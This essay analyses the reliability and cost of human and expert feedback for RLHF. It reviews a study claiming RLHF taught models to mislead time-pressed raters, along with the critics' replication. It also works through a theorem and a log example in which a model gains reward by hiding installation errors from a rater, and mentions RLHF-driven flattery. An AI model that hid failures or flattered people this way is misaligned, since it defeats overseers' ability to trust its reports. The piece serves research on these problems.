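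In another problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Raters rejected the original program because it looked up the two previous customers, who might not exist. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such obvious flaw, and it passed all five of the raters' tests.

### What the critics found in the code

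Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran this experiment's code as a first step towards building on it. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they report that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. On two-option questions, that strategy scores about 50% regardless of the passage.

They traced this to missing information. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the model during training, which is less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question. For about 86% to 88% of them, it judged that they didn't. (GPT-4o isn't infallible, but it answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full text.)

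The reward model scored the question, the two answers and the argument without the passage, so it couldn't check a quotation or tell whether the answer was right. The main model usually couldn't work out the right answer either, so its main way to get a higher score was to write a more persuasive argument.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward. Using the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. They also wrote new instructions that included, for the reward model, which quotations really appeared in the passage. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

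When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and instructions but removed the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounted for most of the improvement. Even without the passages, though, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original pattern therefore also depended on the older model or its instructions, but they didn't test which.

They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the new model's remaining mistakes were. If raters still approved 70% of them, they would approve about 20 of the 28 wrong answers in every 100, compared with 35 in the original setup and 22 before any RLHF. Training would then have made individual mistakes more persuasive while slightly reducing the number that raters approved.

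### The reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong post, the original team says the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is weak. They never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still consider its deception of human raters unintended, although they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

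The researchers also defend the setup as realistic, because popular training software often shortens inputs and companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may have to do the same. The researchers withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, as earlier experiments had done.

This is a reasonable defence of using a weak judge, because real raters often can't check everything and a reward model trained on their choices will share that weakness. But the people in Wen and colleagues' study could search the passage, and Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in one of the earlier experiments had a tool that verified quotations. The reply is less convincing about the shortened text given to the main model. Hurried raters are likely to supervise poorly, but that doesn't justify hiding the evidence from the model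 that has to answer the question.

The original paper also described its methods as "standard, innocuous practices", and its main text didn't mention either limitation. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the main model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. Readers therefore couldn't have worked out what had happened.

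The dispute is easier to judge as three separate claims: that people miss errors when they are short of time, that training on their approval rewards the errors they miss, and that ordinary RLHF produces an effect as large as the one Wen and colleagues measured.

### Errors that hurried raters miss

The evidence that people miss errors is strong, and the problems with the training code barely affect it. Even before RLHF, raters approved over 40% of the wrong answers about passages and 30% of the wrong programs. The study can't show how much of this was due to the time limit, because nobody judged the same outputs with more time.

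Confident wording makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to sound either authoritative or unsure, then asked crowdworkers, who didn't know about these instructions, to mark any errors. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the texts themselves.

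| Instructed style | Answers that raters marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers found factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters ranked the styles backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. A developer who used their figures to choose a style would have picked the least accurate one. The researchers knew what they were looking for and don't claim that their checks were unbiased, but the gap is too large for bias to explain easily. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

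Hosking and colleagues told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But a typical pair of answers took less than three minutes to check, since raters earned £0.60 per pair and the median rater made over £13 an hour. In that time a rater had to read both answers and check each for seven kinds of error.

Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't have exposed the problem. In an earlier round, agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good.

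A separate group scored the answers for overall quality, and their scores correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68). Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that the tone itself raised the scores. But a reward model trained on such scores could easily learn to favour an assertive tone.

### Why training can reward hidden mistakes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical basis for the claim that training rewards errors people can't see. It studies a rater who judges sensibly but sees only part of what happened, like the raters who watched a robot hand from one misleading camera angle.

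In one example, an AI model installs software while the rater reads a log. The model earns 1 point for installing a driver. It can then try to install a second program, which earns 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The model can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Because the rater dislikes hidden failures, a hidden failure loses another 5 points.

Suppose the second installation works half the time. If it fails and the error is hidden, the log shows only that the driver went in. The rater can't tell whether the model hid a failure (worth 1 − 10 = −9) or stopped after the driver (worth 1). If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, that log looks worth

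0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1 = −1

An honest error message looks worse, because the rater knows that the result is worth 1 − 5 = −4.

| | Errors shown | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True value if the installation works | 11 | 11 |
| True value if it fails | −4 | −9 |
| Apparent value if it fails | −4 | −1 |
| Average true value | 3.5 | 1 |
| Average apparent value | 3.5 | 5 |

Training on the rater's comparisons favours hiding errors, because hiding them appears to be worth 5 points instead of 3.5, though it is really worth only 1. With these numbers, the rater would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 50% before the comparisons favoured honesty.

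The theorem generalises this. Call the behaviour that is truly best "the ideal" and the behaviour that looks best to the rater "the trained behaviour". If the trained behaviour isn't truly best, and the ideal doesn't look best, then the trained behaviour must have a lower true value and a higher apparent value than the ideal. The gap between apparent and true value must therefore be larger for the trained behaviour. That gap is made up of two parts:

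apparent value − true value = average overrating − average underrating

The gap can grow only if the rater overrates the work more, underrates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the harmful form of overrating "deceptive inflation", such as when a model hides its errors. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

A model can waste effort making sure that raters don't underrate its work. A summary of *When Your AIs Deceive You* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives the example of a child who vacuums whichever room the parents are in. The parents see more of the work, but the child doesn't do any more of it, and the noise annoys them. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification". Very suspicious raters can encourage it, because a model then gets higher ratings by proving that it did the work, even when the proof isn't worth the trouble.

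The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who always sees the same thing when the same events occur. It covers missing information, but not a lack of time or expertise. So it fits the reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which was not given the passage, better than it fits their raters, who had the passage but little time to read it.

Developers could correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of their toy examples, and it led to the best behaviour in three. But developers would need to know what the rater believes about the hidden events, and sometimes even knowing this perfectly isn't enough to determine the right behaviour. Showing raters the full record is simpler when they have time to read it.

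### How large the effect is in ordinary training

None of this shows how often ordinary RLHF makes a model more misleading. The theorem applies only where the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best. When a model can find the right answer and the judge can often recognise it, answering correctly may be the easiest way to win approval. This probably happened when Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages.

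The passage results are therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large. They reran only the experiment with the general reward, but the task-specific reward model lacked the passage too, so its results have the same weakness.

The programming result has held up better. The study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and its 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the training, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward came from two easy tests rather than a reward model trained on comparisons, so the result is better evidence about what happens when developers train a model against weak tests than about RLHF as companies usually practise it.

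Other research also suggests that RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test with a marketplace setting, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this incentive has already affected products trained on users' reactions, such as GPT-4o, which learned to flatter people. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is with paid raters.

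The most useful next step would be to repeat the human study with the corrected training setup and give some raters more time. The original study took 150 hours of human work. Raters could earn at most about $60 an hour, so their pay would have totaled at most about $9,000.

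## Professional work: comparisons by lawyers and other specialists

The students and freelancers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had limited time, and few had special knowledge of what they were judging. A developer could instead hire people who do the work for a living. OpenAI and a team based mainly at Stanford University each had such people judge realistic professional work. Both built their datasets to test models, not to train them. But similar training data would require the same kind of experts' time, so the two studies allow a fair estimate of its cost.

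### GDPval: more than an hour per comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and lawyers. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The task writers had 14 years' experience on average and based the tasks on their own past work. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants.

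Other professionals from the same occupations then judged models' attempts at 220 of the tasks. A rater read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained the ranking. The rater decided whether each model's attempt was better than, as good as or worse than the professional's. The style sometimes revealed which model had produced the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

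A comparison took over an hour on average. A rater's first comparison for a given task took 109 minutes, which OpenAI values at $86 using median wages for each occupation. Doing the task took a professional 404 minutes, valued at $361. Judging the work was therefore easier than producing it, as RLHF assumes, but still took more than a quarter of the time.

Checking and redoing a fast model's work takes up most of the time it saves. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than a professional. But Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that if a professional reviewed its attempt and redid the task whenever the attempt fell short, the whole process would be only 1.12 times faster than doing the work unaided.

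OpenAI tested seven models on 220 tasks, with three attempts per task and three raters per attempt. That makes 13,860 comparisons. At an hour each, they add up to nearly seven years of full-time work for one person.

### What 71% agreement means

Two experts who judged the same attempt agreed 70.8% of the time. If they had only two verdicts to choose from, erred independently and were equally accurate, that would imply an accuracy of 82%. But GDPval allowed ties, and the way OpenAI counted them rules out this calculation. It scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and then defined

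agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are the two raters' scores. If one rater prefers the model's work and the other calls it a tie, they count as half in agreement. Two people choosing among the three verdicts at random would agree 56% of the time.

A figure of 70.8% could mean that raters gave the same verdict 70.8% of the time and opposite verdicts the rest of the time. It could also mean that they gave the same verdict only 41.6% of the time and that, whenever they differed, one of them called a tie. These are very different levels of reliability, but both produce the same average.

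Agreement also depends on how good the models are. It was highest for the weaker models, whose work experts could easily tell from a professional's and seldom preferred. If two raters each picked the professional's work at random 80% of the time, without comparing it with the model's, and never called a tie, they would still agree 68% of the time.

A second check avoids the problem with ties. OpenAI took GPT-5's losses and asked other experts how bad each one was. In 23% of these ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. The true rate of reversals may be higher, because one answer option was to disagree with the original rater, so the experts probably knew that rater's decision.

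Some of these disagreements are probably about taste. Experts considered style and layout as well as correctness, and presentation affected the results. GPT-5 often produced PDFs with stray black squares. When OpenAI told it to check its files for such faults before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. It was reasonable to penalise the squares, since a client would object to them too, but two experts could easily differ on how much a messy layout should count against a correct calculation.

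OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Random verdicts would agree with the experts 56% of the time, so the grader's margin over chance was about two thirds of the experts' margin. The grader agreed less with the experts about work by strong OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes it as less reliable than expert raters and not a replacement for them.

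### A million expert comparisons

If each comparison takes an hour and a specialist earns $100 an hour, a million comparisons cost $100 million. At 2,080 hours a year, less some holidays, they would also take about 500 working years, so a thousand specialists could finish in six months. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, by contrast, probably cost a few million dollars.

The $100 hourly rate is a round figure, and advertised pay for specialists varies widely. OpenAI's estimate of $86 for 109 minutes is about $47 an hour, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate the cost of people this experienced. At 109 minutes each and $100 an hour, the million comparisons would cost $182 million.

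A developer may need far fewer. One expert judgement for each of the 40,476 pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $4 million at $100 per judgement. A large company could afford that, but the money would cover only one opinion per pair, and GDPval's experts often disagreed with each other.

### JudgmentBench: two minutes per comparison

Lawyers made comparisons much faster in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, a study by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026). Its 30 tasks come from a private collection owned by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. One task is to make an indemnification clause more favourable to the client, and another is to write questions for potential jurors.

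The researchers wanted to know whether lawyers judge documents better by comparing them or by scoring each one against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This required something like an answer key, which is hard to get for legal work. The outcome of a case isn't a reliable measure of a brief's quality, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

To create differences in quality, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write all the documents, with instructions to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. It wrote 50 versions at each level for every task, so two lawyers rarely saw the same pair.

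Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either compared the three possible pairs or scored all three documents against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. The lawyers alternated between the two methods and couldn't declare a tie when comparing.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
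| Number of judgements | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Individual judgements that favoured the intended better document | 66.9% | 54.2% (ties count as half) |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling all lawyers' judgements | 91% | 57% |

Comparisons took 41% of the time and matched the intended order more often. Pooling them helped a great deal. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If 17 independent raters are each 66.9% accurate, their majority is right 93% of the time, close to the 91% that Yang and colleagues observed. Any two lawyers favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, and the expected rate for independent raters is 55.7%. Their departures from the intended order therefore look independent of one another, and voting can correct such errors. Some of the variation must come from the documents, though,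 since the lawyers read different versions.

Pooling did little to improve the rubrics' results, mainly because documents at two different levels got the same score on a single criterion about three quarters of the time. For example, a criterion might award a point for identifying the clause that lets a lender demand early repayment. All three documents may mention it, and the best one may differ only in how well it explains what the client should do next. These rubrics may also have been a poor match for the qualities that the researchers varied, so the result doesn't show that every rubric would do this badly.

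### Whether the intended order was right

The 67% measures accuracy only if the documents meant to be better really were better, and telling a model to write an excellent memo doesn't guarantee one. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of creating the differences and found this one realistic. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare the documents, it preferred "excellent" to "good" 69 times out of 100, and "good" to "intermediate" 67 times. The researchers could have made the differences more obvious but didn't want the comparisons to be trivial.

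If the intended order is sometimes wrong, the lawyers may be better judges than they appear. Suppose it is wrong for 22% of pairs, and lawyers pick the truly better document 80% of the time. They would then match the intended order

0.78 × 80% + 0.22 × 20% = 67%

of the time, because on the mislabelled pairs they match it only by making a mistake.

The figure could also overstate the lawyers' accuracy. In 99.3% of the pairs, the document meant to be better was also the longer one, so a lawyer who just preferred long documents would have looked accurate. To test this, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, after Claude had rewritten the weaker document in each pair to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

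The researchers used a simple model to separate the effect of length from everything else. Let L be the number of percentage points that an excellent document gains from being longer, and Q the points it gains from its other qualities. If being shorter hurts it exactly as much as being longer helped, then

- before the rewrite: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the rewrite: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. If both documents were the same length, lawyers would choose the excellent one 57% of the time, so about two thirds of their advantage over guessing was associated with length. The estimate is rough, since the data are compatible with any Q from 0.7 to 13.2.

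Lawyers may have been right to favour length. A longer memo may cover more of the exceptions a client needs to know about, and Claude may have improved the weaker documents while lengthening them. In the original pairs, lawyers were no more likely to choose the longer document when the difference in length was large than when it was small, which suggests that they weren't judging by length alone.

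Many of the lawyers must have skimmed, even though they could reuse some of their reading because all three comparisons for a task used the same three documents. In half the pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other. At 250 words a minute, those extra words alone take more than two minutes to read, longer than the median comparison. Yang and colleagues accept that shortcuts such as favouring longer documents may explain part of the time saved. Lawyers who took longer than the median matched the intended order 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the faster ones.

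Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice matched it least often, 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less careful, less impressed by length, or looking for something other than the six qualities the researchers had chosen. There were only seven of them, so the difference could also be due to chance. Still, the result doesn't support hiring only senior partners on the assumption that they are the best raters.

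### What the lawyers' time was worth

Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at $48,500, an average of $15.80 for each of the 3,069 judgements. That average combines two very different hourly rates. Eleven lawyers from two large firms worked for free through their firms' pro bono programmes, and the researchers valued their time at $1,000 an hour. The other 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI. The researchers valued their time at $125 an hour, the midpoint of the $100 to $150 that Snorkel typically paid.

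The lawyers spent 242 hours on the judgements. The $48,500 figure implies that about 21 of those hours came from the law firms and 221 from Snorkel's lawyers, so the firms supplied 9% of the time but 43% of the value. The average judgement would have cost $9.87 if every lawyer had cost $125 an hour, and $79 at $1,000 an hour.

Comparisons cost less than this average because they took less time. The table uses median times, so it leaves out the cost of unusually slow judgements.

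| Type of judgement | Time | Hourly rate | Cost each | Cost of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval comparison, round figures | 1 hour | $100 | $100 | $100 million |
| JudgmentBench comparison | 1.92 minutes | $125 | $4.00 | $4 million |
| JudgmentBench comparison, law-firm rate | 1.92 minutes | $1,000 | $32 | $32 million |
| JudgmentBench rubric score | 4.73 minutes | $125 | $9.85 | $9.9 million |

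Even at the law-firm rate, a two-minute comparison costs a third as much as an hour of a GDPval specialist's time. The difference in cost depends more on how long raters spend than on what they earn. GDPval's raters had to open spreadsheets and slides, consult the reference files and justify their rankings, while JudgmentBench's lawyers were told to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgement and could leave out comments. Neither study varied the time allowed for the same work, so they can't show how much the extra time improves accuracy. A developer considering a large order could find out fairly cheaply by having a few lawyers judge the same pairs in two minutes and then again in an hour.

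### Criteria that experts agree on

JudgmentBench's rubrics did little better than guessing, but rubrics can produce almost perfect agreement if their criteria are purely factual. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from November, tests models on 200 professional tasks that involve reading images such as floor plans, circuit diagrams and X-rays. For 50 of the tasks, three experts independently checked one model's work against the rubric and marked each criterion as passed or failed. Any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, calculated with GDPval's formula but without ties.

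Singh and colleagues expected such high agreement because the criteria are objective. Each criterion gives the correct value and how far an answer may differ from it, or names something the work must include. In one task, the model has to use two charts to trace how staff on leave moved between 15 departments, then rank the departments. A criterion might name the department that belongs at the top. An expert can check this by looking at the ranking, without having to judge whether the report is good.

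The experts checked only high-weight criteria, and the researchers removed some repetitive passes from work that had scored well. Leaving out easy passes probably made agreement harder to reach. But experts might agree less about low-weight criteria, which often concern formatting.

Stating the answer in the criterion also makes grading easy to automate. An AI grader without access to the task's input files agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time. Its errors were more often too lenient than too strict.

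When raters use a rubric, its author still has to make the difficult judgements. An expert spent three to eight hours on each MKA task, collecting the files, solving the task, and deciding what to check and how much each item should count. A second expert reviewed the result. If both overlooked a mistake in the expected answer, raters who followed the rubric would all reject correct work, and their agreement would still be close to 100%.

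A rubric that only lists facts misses much of what a client pays for. A report can contain every expected figure and still recommend the wrong option, make the main point hard to find, or include a serious error that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. A rater who compares two whole reports can consider all of this, although the lawyers' comparisons in JudgmentBench show that length may also affect the rater's choice.

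Someone must also decide how to combine the criteria into an overall score. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) graded models on business school cases, using rubrics based on the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, but it met all of them on only 49.6% of the questions. That work could be excellent or mediocre, depending on whether the missed criteria were essential, which a simple count doesn't show.

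Rubrics cost more to set up than comparisons but can be reused. At $100 an hour, writing an MKA task and its rubric costs $300 to $800, as much as three to eight GDPval comparisons. An AI grader can then apply the rubric to any number of outputs, including those from future models. A comparison covers only the outputs the rater saw, and it loses value as the model changes.

Rubrics also become less useful as models improve. Four slightly older models had already passed 6,396 of MKA's 14,284 criteria in at least two of three attempts each. Those criteria can still show when a model gets worse, but they barely distinguish between strong models, so experts have to keep writing harder ones.

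A developer could also combine rubrics with comparisons. OpenAI gave its automated grader for GDPval both a rubric and a pair of outputs, according to the published version of Patwardhan and colleagues' paper. Yang and colleagues suggest that human raters could use a rubric before comparing two documents. At the median times in their study, scoring both documents and then comparing them would take a lawyer about 11 minutes and cost $24 at Snorkel's rate. That is six times the price of a comparison alone, but the lawyer would have checked the facts before choosing.

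## Psychiatrists and safety researchers: experts who disagree

The lawyers who compared legal documents often disagreed, but their errors looked independent, so pooling their votes removed most of the errors. Pooling works less well when experts read the same answer carefully and want different things from it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied psychiatrists who judged chatbots' answers to messages about mental health. Such advice has no answer key, because its effects may take months to appear and nobody can see how the same person would have done with different advice.

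### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Three certified psychiatrists scored the same 360 answers, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of any harm it might do. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and discussing practice cases.

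Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between the raters or random error. It would be 1 if all three psychiatrists always gave an answer the same score, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. For the eight qualities, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Across all the scores it was 0.269, so differences between the answers accounted for about 27% of the variation.

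Averaging several raters helps. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises the reliability from 0.269 to 0.525. Nine psychiatrists would raise it above 0.75, which is excellent by the same rule of thumb, but the quality with the lowest reliability would need 32. Even then, the average would be stable but might not match what any of the 32 thought.

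Differences in strictness lower the intraclass correlation, so it may also make the psychiatrists look further apart than they would in comparisons. Suppose one psychiatrist scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. The variance between answers is 1 and the variance between raters is 2, so the intraclass correlation is 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33, which counts as poor. But both put the answers in the same order, so they would agree on every comparison. In the study, the most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. Jafari and colleagues didn't ask for comparisons, so we can't tell how often the three would have preferred the same answer.

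### Why the psychiatrists disagreed

Reliability was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which concerns how clearly the chatbot explains its limits. The strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. In an interview, this psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the lenient one gave a 4.

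The researchers also calculated how far the three scores for an answer typically lay from their average. The distance was greatest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602 points) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566). It was smallest for answers about ADHD (0.461). These differences are modest on a five-point scale, though the gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance. Even modest extra disagreement is a problem for answers about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, because those are the ones a developer most needs to get right.

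The interviews suggest that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. The lenient one asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat and not try again. The strict one stressed that advice suited to one culture could be completely wrong for another, and that a chatbot has very little information about the reader.

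All three positions are defensible, but the study can't show how common they are. The researchers chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches, but only one for each approach, so it is hard to tell whether a psychiatrist's scores reflect a school of thought or a personal habit. Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how similar their scores would have been a month later.

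Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped, and worry that long discussions would make experts conform. As one psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." But a developer could settle the dispute about disclaimers by replacing the score with a factual question, such as whether the answer says it comes from an AI. The psychiatrists would probably agree on that almost every time. The developer would then have to decide whether to require the disclaimer, which would mean siding with one psychiatrist against another.

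### Judging research that nobody has done

Research proposals are hard to judge for a different reason, because their value depends on results that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict experienced researchers' preferences among proposals for AI safety research. The project came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One was to test whether working inside a monitoring system teaches a model things that would help it attack that system. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers judged each set of three. They worked alone at first, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

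Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't been in the same discussion. The number of checks is in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
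| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Across all judgements, agreement was slightly lower after the discussions than before. The headline rise from 53% to 68% compares all judgements before discussion with only the confident judgements after it, which are less than a fifth of the total.

Filtering can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. For example, if researchers agree 90% of the time on 20 clear pairs of proposals and 50% of the time on 80 toss-ups, their overall agreement is 58%. Removing the toss-ups raises it to 90%.

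The discussions may still have helped. Agreement on confident judgements was nine points higher afterwards, and averaging the two partners' earlier scores brought no such gain. Perhaps talking to a colleague showed researchers which of their opinions were solid. With only 65 and 76 checks, though, the difference could easily be chance.

### From 68% to 77%

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the same researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They included pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which gave them many more to choose from. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which reduced the total to 92.

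Other researchers agreed with the chosen labels an estimated 77% of the time. Often no single person outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal, sometimes from different people, and compared them. On the 50 pairs where one outside person had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Applying the limit in other ways removed different pairs and gave estimates between 70% and 82%.

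These filters make sense for a test, where a developer wants labels that other experts would support. But the 77% applies only to cases where someone saw a large difference and felt sure. A research manager can't skip the other cases, and on those the researchers did no better than chance. The labels also depend heavily on one person, who supplied 38 of the 92.

Filtering is expensive too. The researchers spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes discussing each batch of five questions. With nine batches and four people per batch, that comes to 90 hours, or nearly an hour for each pair in the final test. At $100 an hour, labeling each of those pairs would cost about $98, almost the same as the hour-long GDPval comparison.

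### How the models did

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the label 60% of the time. Every other model's score was within the range that guessing could produce, which is wide because there are only 92 pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the problem was how the models interpreted the task. Baig and colleagues told the human raters not to worry about how well a proposal answered the research question. The models got the same instruction but often favoured the better answer anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. A model this far below chance is probably applying a consistent rule that the researchers didn't share.

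The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because the 77% comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, whereas each model worked alone.

A more serious objection is that the researchers had very little time. Each spent about six minutes alone on each proposal and four more discussing it. The proposals were only around 250 words long, but judging one well may require looking up earlier work or thinking through how an experiment could fail. When Baig and colleagues collected judgements of longer proposals without any discussion, raters agreed only about half the time, and the team concluded that the raters had needed more time as well as a discussion. Nobody has tested whether these researchers would agree more if they had an hour per proposal, so the low agreement shows that quick expert judgements are unreliable but is much weaker evidence about careful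 ones.

### Answers without opinions

Some raters may have no view to report but answer anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF often treats such answers as real preferences. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

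One way to find such answers is to show a rater the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public collection of feedback on many models, for cases where this had happened by accident. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. It's hard to see what opinion could explain those scores. Another rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. This rater may have had real reasons both times, since a neutral answer can seem fair or evasive depending on what the rater notices.

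The team also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. For requests that differed only in wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

When Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the others raised the scores. If the inconsistent raters had only added random noise, removing them should have moved the average score very little.

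This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Someone who rates nearly every request at 95 or above will look very consistent, because their ratings have little room to vary. Removing inconsistent raters could give more influence to people who rate almost everything as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better, so the problem may be smaller for many ordinary comparisons than for ratings of harm.

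### Which disagreements money can reduce

Experts may disagree because someone made a mistake or had no real opinion, or because they hold different values or follow different schools of thought in their profession. Extra spending has a different effect in each case.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What more money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | A researcher misreads a proposal | Reduce errors by buying more time, discussion or votes |
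| Missing opinions | A rater scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 | Find such answers by repeating questions; more time may help some raters form a view |
| Real differences | Two psychiatrists want different disclaimers | Measure how common each view is, but not decide between them |

The discussions in TASTE give a rough idea of how common different causes of disagreement are. Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause, using summaries of the recordings. About a third came from misreading a proposal, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work. More time and clearer writing could fix most of those. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and more time might not change that.

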